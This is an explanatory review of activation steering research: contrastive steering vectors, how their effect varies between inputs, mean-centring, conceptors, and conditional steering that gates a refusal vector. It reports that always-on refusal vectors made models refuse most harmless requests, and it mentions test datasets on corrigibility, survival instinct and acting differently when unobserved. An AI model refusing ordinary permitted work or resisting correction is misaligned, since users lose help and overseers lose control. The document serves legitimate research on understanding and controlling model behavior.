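# Conditional, optimized and trained activation steering: does it work more reliably than fixed vectors?

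## Fixed steering vectors and how their effect varies between inputs

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes when predicting the next word. The model's weights and the prompt stay the same. The original form of the technique uses a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the activations at a chosen point in the same way for every input. Researchers have used steering vectors to make chat models more or less sycophantic, inclined to refuse requests, or prone to invent facts.

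A fixed steering vector takes only minutes to compute on a single graphics processor, but tests in 2024 showed that its effect varies widely between inputs and is sometimes the opposite of what the user intended. Researchers have since proposed several more elaborate methods to fix this.

### The residual stream and the difference-in-means vector

Most language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and sends them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running vector of activations, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

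h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + block(h(ℓ − 1))

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, and "block" is that layer's computation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the 2023 Meta model used in much of this research, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. A vector added after layer 13 stays in the stream as input to the remaining 19 layers unless one of them cancels it.

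Many properties that people have names for, such as sentiment, truthfulness or refusal, seem to correspond to directions in activation space, so that moving an activation along the direction makes the property more pronounced in the output. Steering relies on this empirical observation. The general claim is called the linear representation hypothesis.

The best-known recipe for finding such a direction is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. It starts from contrastive pairs. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question twice, once with the answer that shows the behavior and once with the answer that does not. One dataset, on preference for immediate rewards, offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The positive text ends with the letter of the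 first option and the negative text with the letter of the second. Because the two texts differ in a single token, subtracting their activations cancels most of what concerns the question itself and leaves what concerns the choice. The steering vector is the average of these differences over all N pairs:

v = (1/N) · Σ [a(x, y⁺) − a(x, y⁻)]

where a(x, y⁺) is the activation at the answer letter when question x ends with the target answer, and a(x, y⁻) the activation when it ends with the opposite one. This is the difference-in-means vector, since it equals the mean of the positive activations minus the mean of the negative ones. No training is involved. An earlier recipe, activation addition, used a single pair of prompts; Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds to reduce noise.

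Steering replaces h at the chosen layer with h + αv. The steering coefficient α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the behavior.

Suppose each activation has two numbers instead of 4,096. The first pair of texts gives (3, 1) for the positive text and (1, 1) for the negative, a difference of (2, 0). The second gives (5, 1) and (1, 3), a difference of (4, −2). The steering vector is the mean of these differences, (3, −1). With α = 0.5, steering adds (1.5, −0.5) to every input's activation, so (0, 2) becomes (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 0) becomes (5.5, −0.5).

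Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer, found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model, and added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. They reported averages over 50 held-out questions per behavior. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a coefficient of +1 raised the mean probability of the target answer for six of the seven behaviors, including from 0.57 to 0.83 for corrigibility (willingness to accept changes to its goals) and from 0.35 to 0.63 for survival instinct. For sycophancy, it fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60. These averages do not show on how many of the 50 questions the probability rose.

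### Steerability, and the inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at the individual questions. Their measure starts from the logit difference between the two answers,

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

which is positive when the model leans toward the target answer. They computed m at seven steering coefficients, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line through the seven points. Steerability is the slope of that line. Because the coefficients lie symmetrically around zero and their squares add up to 7, the least-squares slope reduces to a short sum:

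s = (1/7) · Σ α · m(α)

A steerability of +2 means that each additional unit of α raises the logit difference by about 2, which multiplies the odds of the target answer over its opposite by roughly 7.4. A steerability of zero means the vector has no systematic effect. An input with negative steerability is called anti-steerable, because increasing α lowers the odds of the target answer.

The slope is a linear function of the m values, so the steerability of a dataset's average curve is the mean of the steerabilities of its inputs. If a dataset has six inputs with a steerability of +2 and four with −1, the mean is (12 − 4)/10 = +0.8. That number alone suggests that the vector works, even though 40% of the inputs move the wrong way. Ten inputs that all have a steerability of +0.8 would produce the same mean, but only in that case would the vector suit a user who needs every answer to shift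 in the intended direction. The median can also mislead, since it is +2 in the first dataset.

Tan and colleagues tested two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, on 40 datasets. Most of the datasets came from a collection of model-written multiple-choice questions about personality, political and ethical views, and potentially dangerous dispositions. In every dataset, steerability varied widely between inputs and was negative for some of them. In several datasets, it was negative for almost half. For some behaviors, the inputs formed a single cluster around a high median. For others, such as the preference for immediate rewards, they formed two clusters, and sometimes one of these was negative. Some behaviors had a median so low that the vector could not be said to steer them, and a new search over layers for the worst datasets did not help.

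Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues randomized whether A or B stood for the target answer before extracting the vectors, and did the same with Yes and No where a dataset used them, so the vectors should not have contained a preference for one letter. Steerability still differed, often by a lot, depending on which letter or word represented the target. One of the corrigibility datasets steered better when the target was B, a self-awareness dataset steered better when it was A, and across datasets steering tended to work better when it was Yes. They called this a steerability bias, to distinguish it from the familiar tendency of models to favor the letter A or the word Yes. A plain preference for A adds the same amount to m at every coefficient and doesn't change the slope, so the usual corrections for it don't affect steerability.

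The bias may also explain how nearly 50% of a dataset's inputs can be anti-steerable. A vector that only raised the logit of B relative to A would have a positive slope on the half of the questions where B is the target and a negative slope on the other half. The letter and the Yes/No wording explained much of the variance between inputs in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others, so the format is one cause among several.

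In their second set of tests, Tan and colleagues changed the prompts, because a steering vector will usually have to work under system messages and user instructions that were absent when it was computed. They inserted sentences that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. For the dataset on whether the model believes itself unobserved, the inserted sentence told the model either that it believes humans are watching it or that it believes they are not. They applied vectors computed from plain prompts to these altered prompts, and also applied vectors computed under one system prompt to prompts where the user's instruction encouraged the opposite behavior.

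Behaviors that steered well under the original prompts also tended to steer well under the changed ones. The Spearman rank correlation between the two settings, where 1 means an identical ordering, was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. This correlation was computed across datasets, so it doesn't show how individual inputs respond. It also doesn't measure the level of steerability, which was lower on average under the changed prompts, more clearly so for Qwen. Transfer was somewhat better where the unsteered model behaved similarly in the two settings, but the relation was weak (the gap in behavior and the success of transfer correlated at −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). This is a drawback for a control method, since people mostly want to steer a model toward something it does not already do.

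The study is now dated, since it tested two small, old models and used only multiple-choice questions. Its lasting contribution was to measure the effect of steering on each input, which earlier work had not done. Later methods were designed to improve on its results.

### Why a constant shift fails on some inputs

A fixed vector shifts the activations for every input by the same amount at the steered layer. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, called this a major limitation of CAA because the method ignores how much of the behavior the model already shows in a given context, so the coefficient alone does not determine how strongly the model shows the behavior after steering.

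The geometry is easy to write down with a coordinate from Braun (2025), whose master's thesis at the University of Tübingen, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined the causes of the problem. Draw a line through the mean of the negative activations and the mean of the positive ones, and number it so that the negative mean lies at −1 and the positive mean at +1. With μ as the midpoint, an activation h has the position

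p(h) = 2 · (h − μ) · v / |v|²

Adding αv to h raises p by 2α for every input. At α = 1, an input at the negative mean moves to the positive mean, as intended. An input at −4 moves only to −2, which is still far on the negative side, and an input at +1 moves to +3, beyond the range of typical positive examples.

This explains why the effect of steering varies in size but not why it is sometimes reversed, since p rises for every input. The layers above the steered one are nonlinear, so the effect of the added vector depends on the rest of the activation. If they were linear, adding the same vector would change the logits by the same amount for every input. For some inputs, v evidently does not represent the behavior at all.

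Braun looked for signs of this in the training pairs. He tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 of the multiple-choice datasets, using 250 pairs to compute each vector and 500 questions to test it. He reports that steering at α = 1 lowered the logit difference on about a third of all test inputs, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets steering would work poorly on.

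One measure is directional agreement, the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the mean of all the differences. It is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The mean resembles the individual differences when they point in similar directions, but when they don't, they partly cancel and the mean is shorter. In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were on average about twice as long as their mean. In the least steerable ones they were more than four times as long, so averaging had cancelled most of what each pair contributed. The lengths of the individual differences varied to a similar degree in both kinds of dataset. Braun concluded that steering problems come mainly from the vector's direction rather than its strength.

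The other predictor is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering direction. Braun measured this with the discriminability index d′, the distance between the two class means divided by their pooled standard deviation. On the line described above, the means are 2 apart, so d′ is 2 divided by that standard deviation. A high d′ means that each class forms a tight group, so a constant shift carries one onto the other. If the groups overlap because d′ is low, position on the line predicts the behavior poorly and any single offset misplaces many inputs. Datasets with a higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

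The thesis also reports that other directions, learned by a linear classifier from the same activations, separated the classes completely even in the datasets where steering works badly. This is weak evidence that a better steering vector existed, because each test involved 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, where some hyperplane will divide almost any set of points into almost any two groups.

Better training prompts did not solve the problem either. Braun compared seven ways of writing the contrastive pairs, with and without explicit instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Every type of prompt had a positive average effect, but each also moved between 29% and 43% of the test inputs the wrong way. Datasets that steered badly with one type mostly steered badly with the others,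 and Braun takes this as a sign that the problem lies in how the model represents the behavior. This explanation fits whole datasets better than single inputs. On single inputs, the effects of the seven vectors correlated much less, and for some pairs of prompt types the correlation was negative, so which inputs move the wrong way depends partly on which vector is used.

All of this comes from one model. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the search for predictors to six newer ones from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and to 38 datasets that covered truthfulness and safety as well as personas. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

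SNR = |v|² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative ones)

The ratio resembles d′ but accounts for scatter in all dimensions rather than only along the steering direction. It correlated with steerability at 0.76 across all models and at 0.69 to 0.82 within individual models. Controlling for dataset or layer barely changed the correlation. Directional agreement predicted steerability nearly as well, but the intrinsic dimension of the differences, a more elaborate geometric measure, predicted it poorly.

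To find out what the ratio measures, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from a known "true" direction plus a random mixture of other features, then computed the difference-in-means vector from them. The ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely this vector matched the true direction, and only weakly with how many other features were active. This suggests that steering works to the extent that averaging recovers the right direction. But the artificial activations were built around a single true direction, and behaviors that steer badly may not have one. A correlation of 0.76 also leaves about 40% of the variance between cases unexplained. The ratio describes a whole dataset, so it can help users avoid behaviors that steer badly, but it cannot identify the inputs on which an otherwise good vector will backfire.

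*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), a study of many behaviors, reports that measures of separation predict steering success poorly. With more contrastive examples, the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank while steering improved. This may conflict less than it seems with findings that separation matters, because d′ and the signal-to-noise ratio measure the distance between two groups relative to their scatter rather than the raw distance.

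*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applies the model's final output step to the activations at an intermediate layer and counts how often the correct answer ranks first. Across 24 families of simple two-way concepts and five models, a concept's best score at any layer correlated with its strongest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91. Difference-in-means vectors failed when a concept was present in the activations in a form that this readout misses. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the readout missed all five of the factual concepts that Billa examined layer by layer at the middle layer, where people usually steer, and steering there had no effect. The strong correlation held only among concepts matched for format and number of possible answers. Among the five unmatched concepts it was 0.18 and statistically indistinguishable from zero, which limits the test's use on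 the mixed behaviors people want to steer.

### Evidence from more models

The widest survey of models is *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025), which tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It tested three methods related to CAA, but not CAA itself. DoLa contrasts the last layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer to favor factual answers. Function vectors and task vectors both compress a few worked examples, such as words with their antonyms or countries with their capitals, into a single vector, so that the model can do the task without seeing the examples. Function vectors are more similar to CAA because they are added to the residual stream, whereas task vectors replace the activation altogether.

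DoLa gave a clear benefit on the original Llama model, for which its inventors had reported results, and some on Pythia. On most of the other eight models it changed little, and on a few it did harm. For the two vector methods, Da Silva and colleagues took the accuracy that each model reaches with five worked examples in its prompt as the standard, and counted how many combinations of model and task came close to it:

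| Method | At least 50% of five-example accuracy | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Each entry uses the layer that worked best for that combination, so someone who has to pick a layer in advance should expect weaker results. The gap between the first two rows shows how much the results depend on tuning. The best layer, strength and number of attention heads differed between models and between tasks, and a user could not have predicted them from model size or architecture.

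These results seem to conflict with a claim by Tan and colleagues, based on a rank correlation of 0.769 between Llama and Qwen, that steerability depends mostly on the dataset and only slightly on the model. Both can be true, since a rank correlation only requires the same behaviors to be easy or hard to steer in both models, and one model could still respond much less to all of them. The methods also differ. The larger survey's caution about settings still applies to CAA, because a layer and coefficient that work well for one model are no guide to what will work for another.

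### Four measures of reliability

The studies above use "reliable" in several senses. Four measurements should be kept separate because a method can improve on one and get worse on another.

The ten-input example lacks evenness across in-distribution inputs, those from the same source as the training examples. Researchers usually measure evenness by the share of anti-steerable inputs and the spread of steerability between inputs. Tan and colleagues count an input as anti-steerable if it has a negative slope over seven coefficients, while Braun counts it if its logit difference falls at a coefficient of 1, so their percentages are not strictly comparable.

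A vector transfers to changed prompts if it keeps its effect out of distribution, under wording, topics or instructions that its training examples did not contain. Tan and colleagues measure this as relative steerability, which is the steerability of the old vector under the new prompts divided by that of a vector computed from the new prompts. A value of 1 means that the old vector steers as well as the new one. The ratio becomes meaningless when the denominator is close to zero, so they left out cases where the denominator was below 0.25.

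The third measure is side effects. Panickssery and colleagues checked their vectors on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge. The unsteered 13-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer a mean probability of 0.63. With coefficients of +1 and −1, this ranged from 0.57 to 0.65, depending on the behavior. Larger coefficients visibly damaged the quality of free text, so they used a narrow range. A method that hardly steers will also do little damage, so side effects are hard to interpret without knowing how strong the intended effect was. Billa divides the gain in the probability of the target answer by the change in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts.

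The last measure is dependence on the training examples, which *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), an evaluation suite, calls sample sensitivity. The suite draws five different training sets of 24 examples for each concept, keeps everything else the same, and takes the standard deviation of the resulting improvement. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) reports that faulty examples can alter both the direction and the length of a vector, and that a change in length alone is enough to hurt performance.

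The number of pairs matters a good deal for difference-in-means vectors. Braun found that vectors from random subsets of 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from all 500 in most datasets, but vectors from 5 to 30 pairs varied widely. When the pairs included an explicit instruction and no filled-in answer, ten were enough for a similarity above 0.95 in most datasets. These vectors barely depended on which examples were used, but they still pushed about as many test inputs the wrong way as the other vectors did.

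## Mean-centring: removing the average activation from the vector

A difference-in-means vector needs counterexamples, such as helpful answers for refusal, but some behaviors, such as writing fantasy stories, have no obvious ones. The simplest alternative is to average the activations over examples of the behavior and add that average to the residual stream, but vectors made this way tend to steer poorly. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) traced the problem to the geometry of the activations and proposed subtracting the model's average activation from the vector.

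### Off-center activations

Most of a language model's activations are offset from zero in a shared direction, whatever the text is about. Researchers call this anisotropy and measure it by the average cosine similarity between pairs of activations, which would be close to zero if the activations pointed equally in all directions. Jorgensen and colleagues found a large offset in the residual stream of older open models (all four sizes of GPT-2, GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B) and a much smaller one in Llama 2.

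They write the activation for the i-th example of a behavior as a sum of three parts:

x(i) = c(i) · f + b + n(i)

Here f is the direction that represents the behavior, c(i) is how strongly the example shows it, b is the shared offset, and n(i) is everything else about the example. If the n(i) average out to zero over many examples, the mean activation approaches c · f + b, where c is the average strength. The offset b is large and carries no information about the behavior. The average over general text, however, is roughly b alone, so subtracting it leaves the part that matters:

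v = (mean over target examples) − (mean over general text)

For general text, Jorgensen and colleagues used 200 short documents from a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data.

Suppose again that each activation has two numbers, and that general text averages (10, 1). Two fantasy stories have activations (9, 5) and (11, 3), with a mean of (10, 4), and sports stories have a mean of (13, 1). The two uncentred vectors, (10, 4) and (13, 1), have a cosine similarity of 0.95, so they push the model in almost the same direction. Subtracting the general-text average leaves (0, 3) and (3, 0), which are at right angles. Adding the uncentred fantasy vector to an input at (9, 2) moves it to (19, 6), far from where any text normally lies, while adding the centred vector moves it to (9, 5).

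Jorgensen and colleagues found a similar effect in a real model, GPT-2 XL. They computed vectors from fantasy, science fiction and sports stories and looked up the tokens each vector promotes most. At layer 29, the uncentred vectors all had the same top five tokens: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centring, the top tokens included "enchanted" and "mystical" for fantasy, "humankind" and "interstellar" for science fiction, and "victorious" and "triumph" for sports.

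### The three original experiments

Jorgensen and colleagues also tested whether centred vectors steer better, adding each vector at a single layer and only at the last token. In the first experiment, GPT-2 Small continued the first halves of 95 toxic comments. One classifier scored the continuations for toxicity and another for positive sentiment. The main centred vector came from 500 short "loving" texts written by GPT-3.5. The baselines were the uncentred average activation on the same texts, an activation-addition vector made from the single pair "Love" and "Hate", and the model without steering. For each method, they used the coefficient that gave the lowest toxicity.

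The centred "loving" vector did best on both scores. A second centred vector, computed from non-toxic comments, also lowered toxicity but hardly raised sentiment, so the choice of target text determines what else changes. Neither classifier measures whether the text makes sense. In the published samples, the "loving" vector often turns the continuation into repetitive talk of love ("She loved everything. She loved herself."), although GPT-2 Small also writes poorly without steering.

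The second experiment tested whether mean-centred vectors could change a story's genre. GPT-2 Small received the first half of a fantasy, science fiction or sports story and wrote 80 more tokens while a vector for another genre was added at layer 3 with a coefficient of 60. Jorgensen and colleagues counted words that occur in the stories of only one genre. In all three pairings, steering made words from the target genre more frequent and words from the original genre less frequent. This shows that centred vectors can change the genre, but the only baseline was the unsteered model, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect is due to centring.

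The third experiment gives the clearest comparison. It tested GPT-J-6B on six tasks, including naming a country's capital, translating English words into French and finding antonyms. It used function vectors in their simplest form, the average activation at the last token of prompts that contain worked examples of a task. At layer 15, the average accuracy was 29.2% with the uncentred vector and 45.7% with the centred one. Most of the gain came from the capitals and translation tasks, and the other four improved only a little.

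Centring raised accuracy at most layers, but not all. Jorgensen and colleagues expected it to help most where the activations are most off-centre, but differences in anisotropy between layers did not predict where it helped. Their account of the problem is therefore incomplete, and users still have to find the right layer by trial and error.

### Why centring leaves a difference-in-means vector unchanged

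Jorgensen and colleagues suspected that contrastive methods already centre their vectors implicitly. For a difference of two means this is exactly true. If m⁺ is the mean activation on examples of the behavior and m⁻ the mean on counterexamples, subtracting any constant b from every activation gives

(m⁺ − b) − (m⁻ − b) = m⁺ − m⁻

In the example above, suppose fantasy stories did have counterexamples, with a mean of (10, −1). The difference-in-means vector would be (10, 4) − (10, −1) = (0, 5). Centring both means on (10, 1) first gives (0, 3) − (0, −2), which is again (0, 5).

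*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this cancellation in models that generate both text and images. In these models, the activations of text tokens and image tokens lie in clearly separate regions. A vector computed from pairs of sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad" can still steer the images. Whatever separates all text from all images is the same in both sentences of a pair, so it cancels when one sentence's activations are subtracted from the other's. In one 8-billion-parameter model, such vectors had on average 84% of the effect of vectors computed from images.

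Centring therefore cannot reduce the share of anti-steerable inputs in contrastive steering. It leaves the vector unchanged, so each input receives the same addition and has the same steerability. The quantities that predict steerability, such as the directional agreement that Braun measured, don't change either, because they depend only on differences between activations and on their scatter. The offset cannot have caused the failures that Tan and colleagues counted, because it had already cancelled out of the vectors they used.

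Mean-centring corrects the estimate of a direction when there is only one set of examples. It needs no training, only a sample of ordinary text in addition to the target examples. This extends steering to concepts that have no natural opposite. For example, *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) subtracts the average over 100 baseline words to obtain vectors for single concepts such as "Jupiter".

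The offset also matters when a method multiplies or projects activations instead of adding a vector to them. Erasing a direction by projection sets every activation's position along that direction to zero, which is not neutral if ordinary activations lie elsewhere. *Centered Ablation* (2026) addresses this by measuring positions from the average activation on harmless inputs. Conditional activation steering also centres activations when it extracts the directions it uses to recognize inputs.

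### Conceptors

A conceptor is a matrix that multiplies the activation, so its effect depends on the input even though nobody trains it by gradient descent. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, compute it from the same examples as an averaged vector. They stack the n example activations as the rows of a matrix X and calculate

R = XᵀX / n and C = R · (R + a⁻² · I)⁻¹

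where I is the identity matrix and a is a setting called the aperture. Steering replaces h with β · C · h, where β sets the scale. The eigenvalue λ of R for a given direction is the mean squared size of the example activations along it, and the conceptor keeps a fraction λ / (λ + a⁻²) of the input's component in that direction. With a = 0.1, a direction with λ = 300 keeps 75% of its component and one with λ = 10 keeps about 9%. The conceptor therefore preserves the directions in which the examples are large and shrinks the others. For activations with 4,096 numbers, it takes up 67 megabytes.

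The centred version subtracts the mean of general text from the examples before computing R. When steering, it subtracts the same mean from the input and adds it back after the multiplication. Postmus and Abreu compared both versions with averaged vectors on GPT-J-6B. They built each vector or conceptor from 100 prompts of worked examples, tested it on 1,000 inputs without examples, and repeated this with five random seeds. The table gives accuracy at the best layer and settings for each combination:

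| Method | Antonyms | Capitalizing | Capitals | English to French | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | 20.5% | 93.2% | 32.0% | 18.9% | 69.7% |
| Averaged vector, centred | 31.2% | 95.0% | 63.9% | 34.3% | 83.3% |
| Conceptor | 52.1% | 96.7% | 81.6% | 59.0% | 91.6% |
| Conceptor, centred | 52.8% | 96.3% | 85.3% | 61.3% | 91.9% |

Centring raised the vectors' accuracy by an average of 14.7 percentage points but the conceptors' by only 1.3, probably because a conceptor never adds a second copy of the offset to the activation. On capitalizing, centring slightly lowered the conceptor's accuracy. Even without centring, the conceptor outperformed the centred vector on every task. Postmus and Abreu did not include a difference-in-means vector. Their tasks also all have one-word answers, so the results are weak evidence about behaviors such as sycophancy.

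### Choosing what to subtract

Tests from 2026 suggest that choosing which text's activations to subtract matters as much as subtracting any at all. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared three vectors on 20 targets, including mentioning coffee, sounding angry and refusing requests. The first was the average of activations from examples of the behavior. The second subtracted the activations of matched counterexamples. The third subtracted, for each prompt, the activation of a shortened version that kept the final question and the start of the answer but dropped the instruction and examples calling for the behavior.

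In Gemma-2-9B, the share of outputs that showed the behavior and stayed readable was 29% with the first vector, 60% with the second and 86% with the third. The order was the same in Llama-3.1-8B (17%, 35% and 55%) and Qwen2.5-7B. Subtracting a reference removes more irrelevant content when the reference closely matches the target text apart from the behavior, and the general text used in mean-centring matches it only loosely. Ye and colleagues also compared six sources of activations. Activations averaged over finished text, which Jorgensen and colleagues used for their "loving" and story vectors, steered worst, and activations from the last token of a prompt that asks for the behavior steered best.

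In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) centred the vector by subtracting the average of many concepts' means instead of the mean of one neutral set. The two resulting vectors differ by whatever all the concept examples have in common relative to the neutral set, so this does not contradict the cancellation argument. They tested the method on AxBench, where a model must work a given concept, such as islands, into answers to unrelated instructions. A judge model rates each answer on the concept, the instruction and fluency, and these ratings combine into a score from 0 to 2. The new vector scored roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points higher than the ordinary difference of means in all three models.

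This kind of centring is still sensitive to the choice of examples. For ten concepts, Xenos and colleagues compared a balanced training set with an equally large one that drew about 90% of its examples from a single cluster of topics. With the skewed set, the centred vector's score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and its cosine similarity with the direction of the overrepresented topic reached 0.849. The skew breaks the assumption that the n(i) average out to zero. Subtracting a general mean removes what all texts share but leaves in anything else the target examples share besides the behavior. Their full method, which also filters out directions in which other concepts vary, still scored 0.543 with the skewed set.

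### Evenness and side effects

None of these experiments reports steerability for individual inputs. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, reporting how often the steered output scored higher than the unsteered one. It tested two Gemma models on 500 held-out prompts for each of three concepts (sentiment, political leaning and depressive language). Steering with plain average activations raised the score on 47% to 61% of prompts. Subtracting the average activation for random sentences gave 48% to 56%, with no consistent gain from centring. Conceptors raised the score on 53% to 72% of prompts.

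However, the comparison is a weak test of centring because each vector was averaged over examples from both ends of its scale. A vector averaged over positive and negative sentences represents emotional language in general, so there is little reason to expect it to make answers more positive.

Centring did coincide with fewer side effects. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues called a combination of settings degenerate if its outputs averaged more than twice the usual length, which mostly meant repetitive or incoherent text. The share of degenerate combinations was 58% with plain averages, 30% with centred ones and 13% with the gentler of two ways of applying conceptors. Both kinds of vector used the same range of coefficients without rescaling. Uncentred vectors contain the offset and are usually longer, so centred vectors may have caused fewer side effects partly because they steered more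 weakly.

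## Conditional activation steering: a classifier that decides when to steer

A fixed vector for refusal makes a chat model refuse nearly every request, harmful or not. In one test, it made Qwen 1.5 Chat, a 1.8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, refuse all 450 harmful requests and 96.4% of 500 harmless ones. Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, still uses a fixed vector but adds it only if the prompt appears to belong to a chosen category. A classifier decides this from the model's activations on the prompt.

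### The condition vector and the threshold

CAST uses two vectors. The behavior vector v is an ordinary steering vector, in this case for refusal. The condition vector c is a direction that distinguishes one category of prompts, such as harmful requests, from other prompts. The steered activation is

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj h)) · α · v, with proj h = (h · c / |c|²) · c

Here proj h is the part of the activation h that lies along c, and sim is the cosine similarity between h and that part. The function f equals 1 if the similarity is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. These values are reversed in layers where the target prompts have the lower similarities.

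Substituting the projection into the cosine formula gives a simpler expression:

sim(h, proj h) = |h · c| / (|h| · |c|)

This is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between h and c. If c is (1, 0), an activation of (3, 4) has a similarity of 3/5 = 0.6 and an activation of (1, 7) has one of about 0.14. With a threshold of 0.3, CAST steers the first but not the second. It would also steer (−3, 4), because the absolute value discards the sign. In practice, Lee and colleagues first pass the projection through tanh, which keeps every component between −1 and 1, and report that this makes the gate more predictable.

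They extracted both vectors from contrasting examples. For refusal, they took 100 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of short everyday tasks, and combined each with 100 typical openings of a refusal and 100 of a compliant answer, which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. They averaged the activations over the tokens of the opening. For a condition vector, they averaged over all tokens of the prompt instead. For both vectors, they then subtracted the mean of all the examples and took the first principal component, the direction along which the centred activations vary most. Each layer has its own pair of vectors.

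The first principal component separates the two groups only if the difference between them is the largest source of variation in the examples. If the prompts vary more in length or subject than in harmfulness, the component may reflect length or subject instead. The gate's formula also uses the activation without centring it, so the offset that all activations share affects every similarity, and the threshold has to allow for it. This may be one reason useful thresholds differ so much between models. They lay between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3, but between 0.4 and 0.6 for the harmfulness condition in Zephyr Beta, a model based on Mistral.

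A grid search sets the gate. It tries combinations of layer, threshold and comparison direction on the training prompts and keeps the one with the highest F1 score:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of triggering prompts that are real targets, and recall is the share of targets that trigger the gate. Lee and colleagues searched only the first half of the layers. The search gave layer 7 and a similarity below 0.048 for Hermes 2 Pro, and layer 8 and a similarity above 0.031 for the small Qwen model. They set the layers and strength of the behavior vector by hand. Most of their experiments took less than an hour to replicate, but Lee and colleagues describe the method as highly sensitive to these settings. CAST uses no gradient descent, but its gate is a classifier fitted to labelled examples, and it can fail on prompts that differ from them.

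CAST checks the condition once, when the model first processes the prompt. If the condition is met, it adds v at every step of the answer. This adds almost no overhead, but CAST cannot start steering if a harmless-looking prompt leads to a harmful answer. It also steers at full strength or not at all. Later methods vary the strength continuously, and *GAPS* (2026) decides separately for each neuron at each generation step.

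### The test on harmful and harmless requests

To build a gate for harmful requests in general, Lee and colleagues had another language model, Mixtral 8x7B, write 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories. They paired each with a random Alpaca instruction. They then tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a collection of requests that safe models are expected to refuse, and 500 new Alpaca instructions. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused without steering, with the refusal vector always on, and with the gate:

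| Model | Harmful, unsteered | Harmful, always on | Harmful, gated | Harmless, unsteered | Harmless, always on | Harmless, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| Danube 3 Chat | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
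| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

The gate removed nearly all of the unwanted refusals and kept most of the wanted ones. In the small Qwen model, the refusal rate rose from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful prompts and from 0% to 2.2% on harmless ones. In Hermes 2 Pro, it rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. Llama 2 Chat 13B, which Meta had trained for safety, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones without any steering.

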